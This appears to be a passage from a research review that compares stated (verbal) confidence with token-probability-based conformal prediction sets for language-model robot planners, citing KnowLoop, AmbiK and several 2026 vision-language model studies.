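KnowLoop's result is compatible with models writing good lists. A model can decide which of five actions fit an instruction by reasoning about the instruction. Stating "80%" requires it to estimate its own reliability, and LLaVA often failed to give a number at all. Stated confidence also depends on more than token probabilities and noise. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a model's internal activations just after it finished an answer. These explained 38% of the variation in its stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. The two measures can therefore rank the same answers differently, though this doesn't show which ranking is better.

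### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare verbalised sets with probability sets on robot tasks using current models. AmbiK is the most recent direct comparison of the two kinds of uncertainty, and the strongest model it tested was GPT-4. The closest newer work either tests only one of the two or uses other tasks.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model to check a robot's proposed actions and builds conformal sets from the model's judgements. Its nonconformity score penalises the model for leaving out any suitable option, so the robot should ask about all the plausible choices rather than guess what the person wants. This brings the aim of calibration closer to what the exact-set rate measures. Neither this study nor the CoFineLLM study by Wang and colleagues includes a list written by the model as a baseline.

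Two studies of models that take images suggest that results for one model may not carry over to another. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested whether models are more confident when they are right about an approaching danger. Qwen was more confident when right, regardless of how much of the preceding scene it had seen. InternVL's confidence was less reliable and varied with the type of input and the length of the history. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares stated and internal confidence in two small models on degraded images. Its title suggests that internal confidence is more informative, which agrees with KnowLoop's experiment, but the models are again small and the task isn't robot planning.

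The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at reasoning and following instructions than GPT-4 Turbo, so their written lists should be better too. Nobody seems to have measured how often those lists contain the right action for a robot. Nobody seems to have calibrated them either, and compared the resulting help rate with that of sets computed from token probabilities.
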